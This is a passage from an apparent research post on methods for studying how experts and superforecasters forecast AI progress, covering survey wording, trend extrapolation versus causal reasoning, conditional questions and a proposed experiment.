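Few people will work this out during a survey, especially when the question runs to three and a half pages. At least one superforecaster admitted having misread it. The institute corrected its wording but defended the format, arguing that panelists' votes can be counted, whereas a belief about "rapid" progress can't be scored objectively. It also said that the error hardly affected the report's main findings, which rested on other evidence as well. But the answers are still hard to interpret because nobody knows which version each person had in mind.

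titotal recommends asking for the person's own probability first and adding questions about the panel that can be scored later. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) kept the two apart in this way. Its experts gave their own forecasts and separately predicted their colleagues' answers, which made it possible to check whether people who understood their colleagues well held different views.

A study of trend heuristics should ask for "your median for the highest score that any model has achieved by 31 December", and explain in a sentence what a median is. The question "What will the score be?" doesn't specify whose forecast the person should give, which model counts or whether the answer is a median or the most likely value, so two people who use the same rule could give different numbers. A short quiz before the first round would catch many misreadings.

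### What if experts reason from causes?

Experts may object that no such rule describes them, because they think about chips, electricity and research rather than just continuing a line. The objection has some merit. Greenblatt extrapolates METR's time horizon but also thinks that fully automating AI research before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that breaks the trend. Forecasters can also agree on a number for opposite reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that some panelists attributed high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue.

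Causal models usually contain trends. For example, the original model behind *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* used METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power an automated coder would need. Astral Codex Ten asks people who reject a trend whether they are modelling its causes and, if so, what their model is. An experiment could ask forecasters the same question. If a forecaster continued only 60% of a trend because electricity is scarce, the regression would correctly estimate γ as 0.6 but would not show the reason.

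The study can also ask participants to explain their forecasts in a sentence or two after a random half of the rounds. Comparing these rounds with the others shows whether having to explain changes the forecasts. Two readers who can't see the numbers then sort the explanations into those that mention only past values and those that mention a cause. If people who name causes really use them, the regression should predict their forecasts less well, at least when the series have real names. The explanations can't replace the forecasts, because people sometimes describe a rule that their own forecast contradicts.

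Conditional questions test causal reasoning more directly. METR (2025) ran a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029. The median was 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. When they assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%.

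The superforecasters seem to have treated that ability as an important cause or sign of faster progress. The experts' figure barely moved, but this doesn't show that they ignored the ability, because someone who is almost sure a condition will be met has already included it in their first answer. The study therefore also needs to ask forecasters how likely they think the condition is. The pilot was also tiny, and some participants apparently understood "three times as fast" differently.

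Conditions also need careful wording because forecasters may infer why a condition came about. "Suppose spending on AI falls by half" might suggest that AI has disappointed investors, and forecasters may lower their forecasts because of that disappointment rather than the drop in spending. "Suppose a new tax halves spending on AI" comes closer to isolating the effect of spending.

In the proposed experiment, half the participants could read a note before round five that a power shortage will halve the growth of computing capacity. The other half would see the same charts without the note. Participants who only extrapolate would make the same forecasts with or without the note until the slowdown appeared in the data. If the note lowers forecasts immediately, people are taking the shortage into account. Later rounds would show whether they keep doing so or return to extrapolating once the slowdown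 is visible in the charts.
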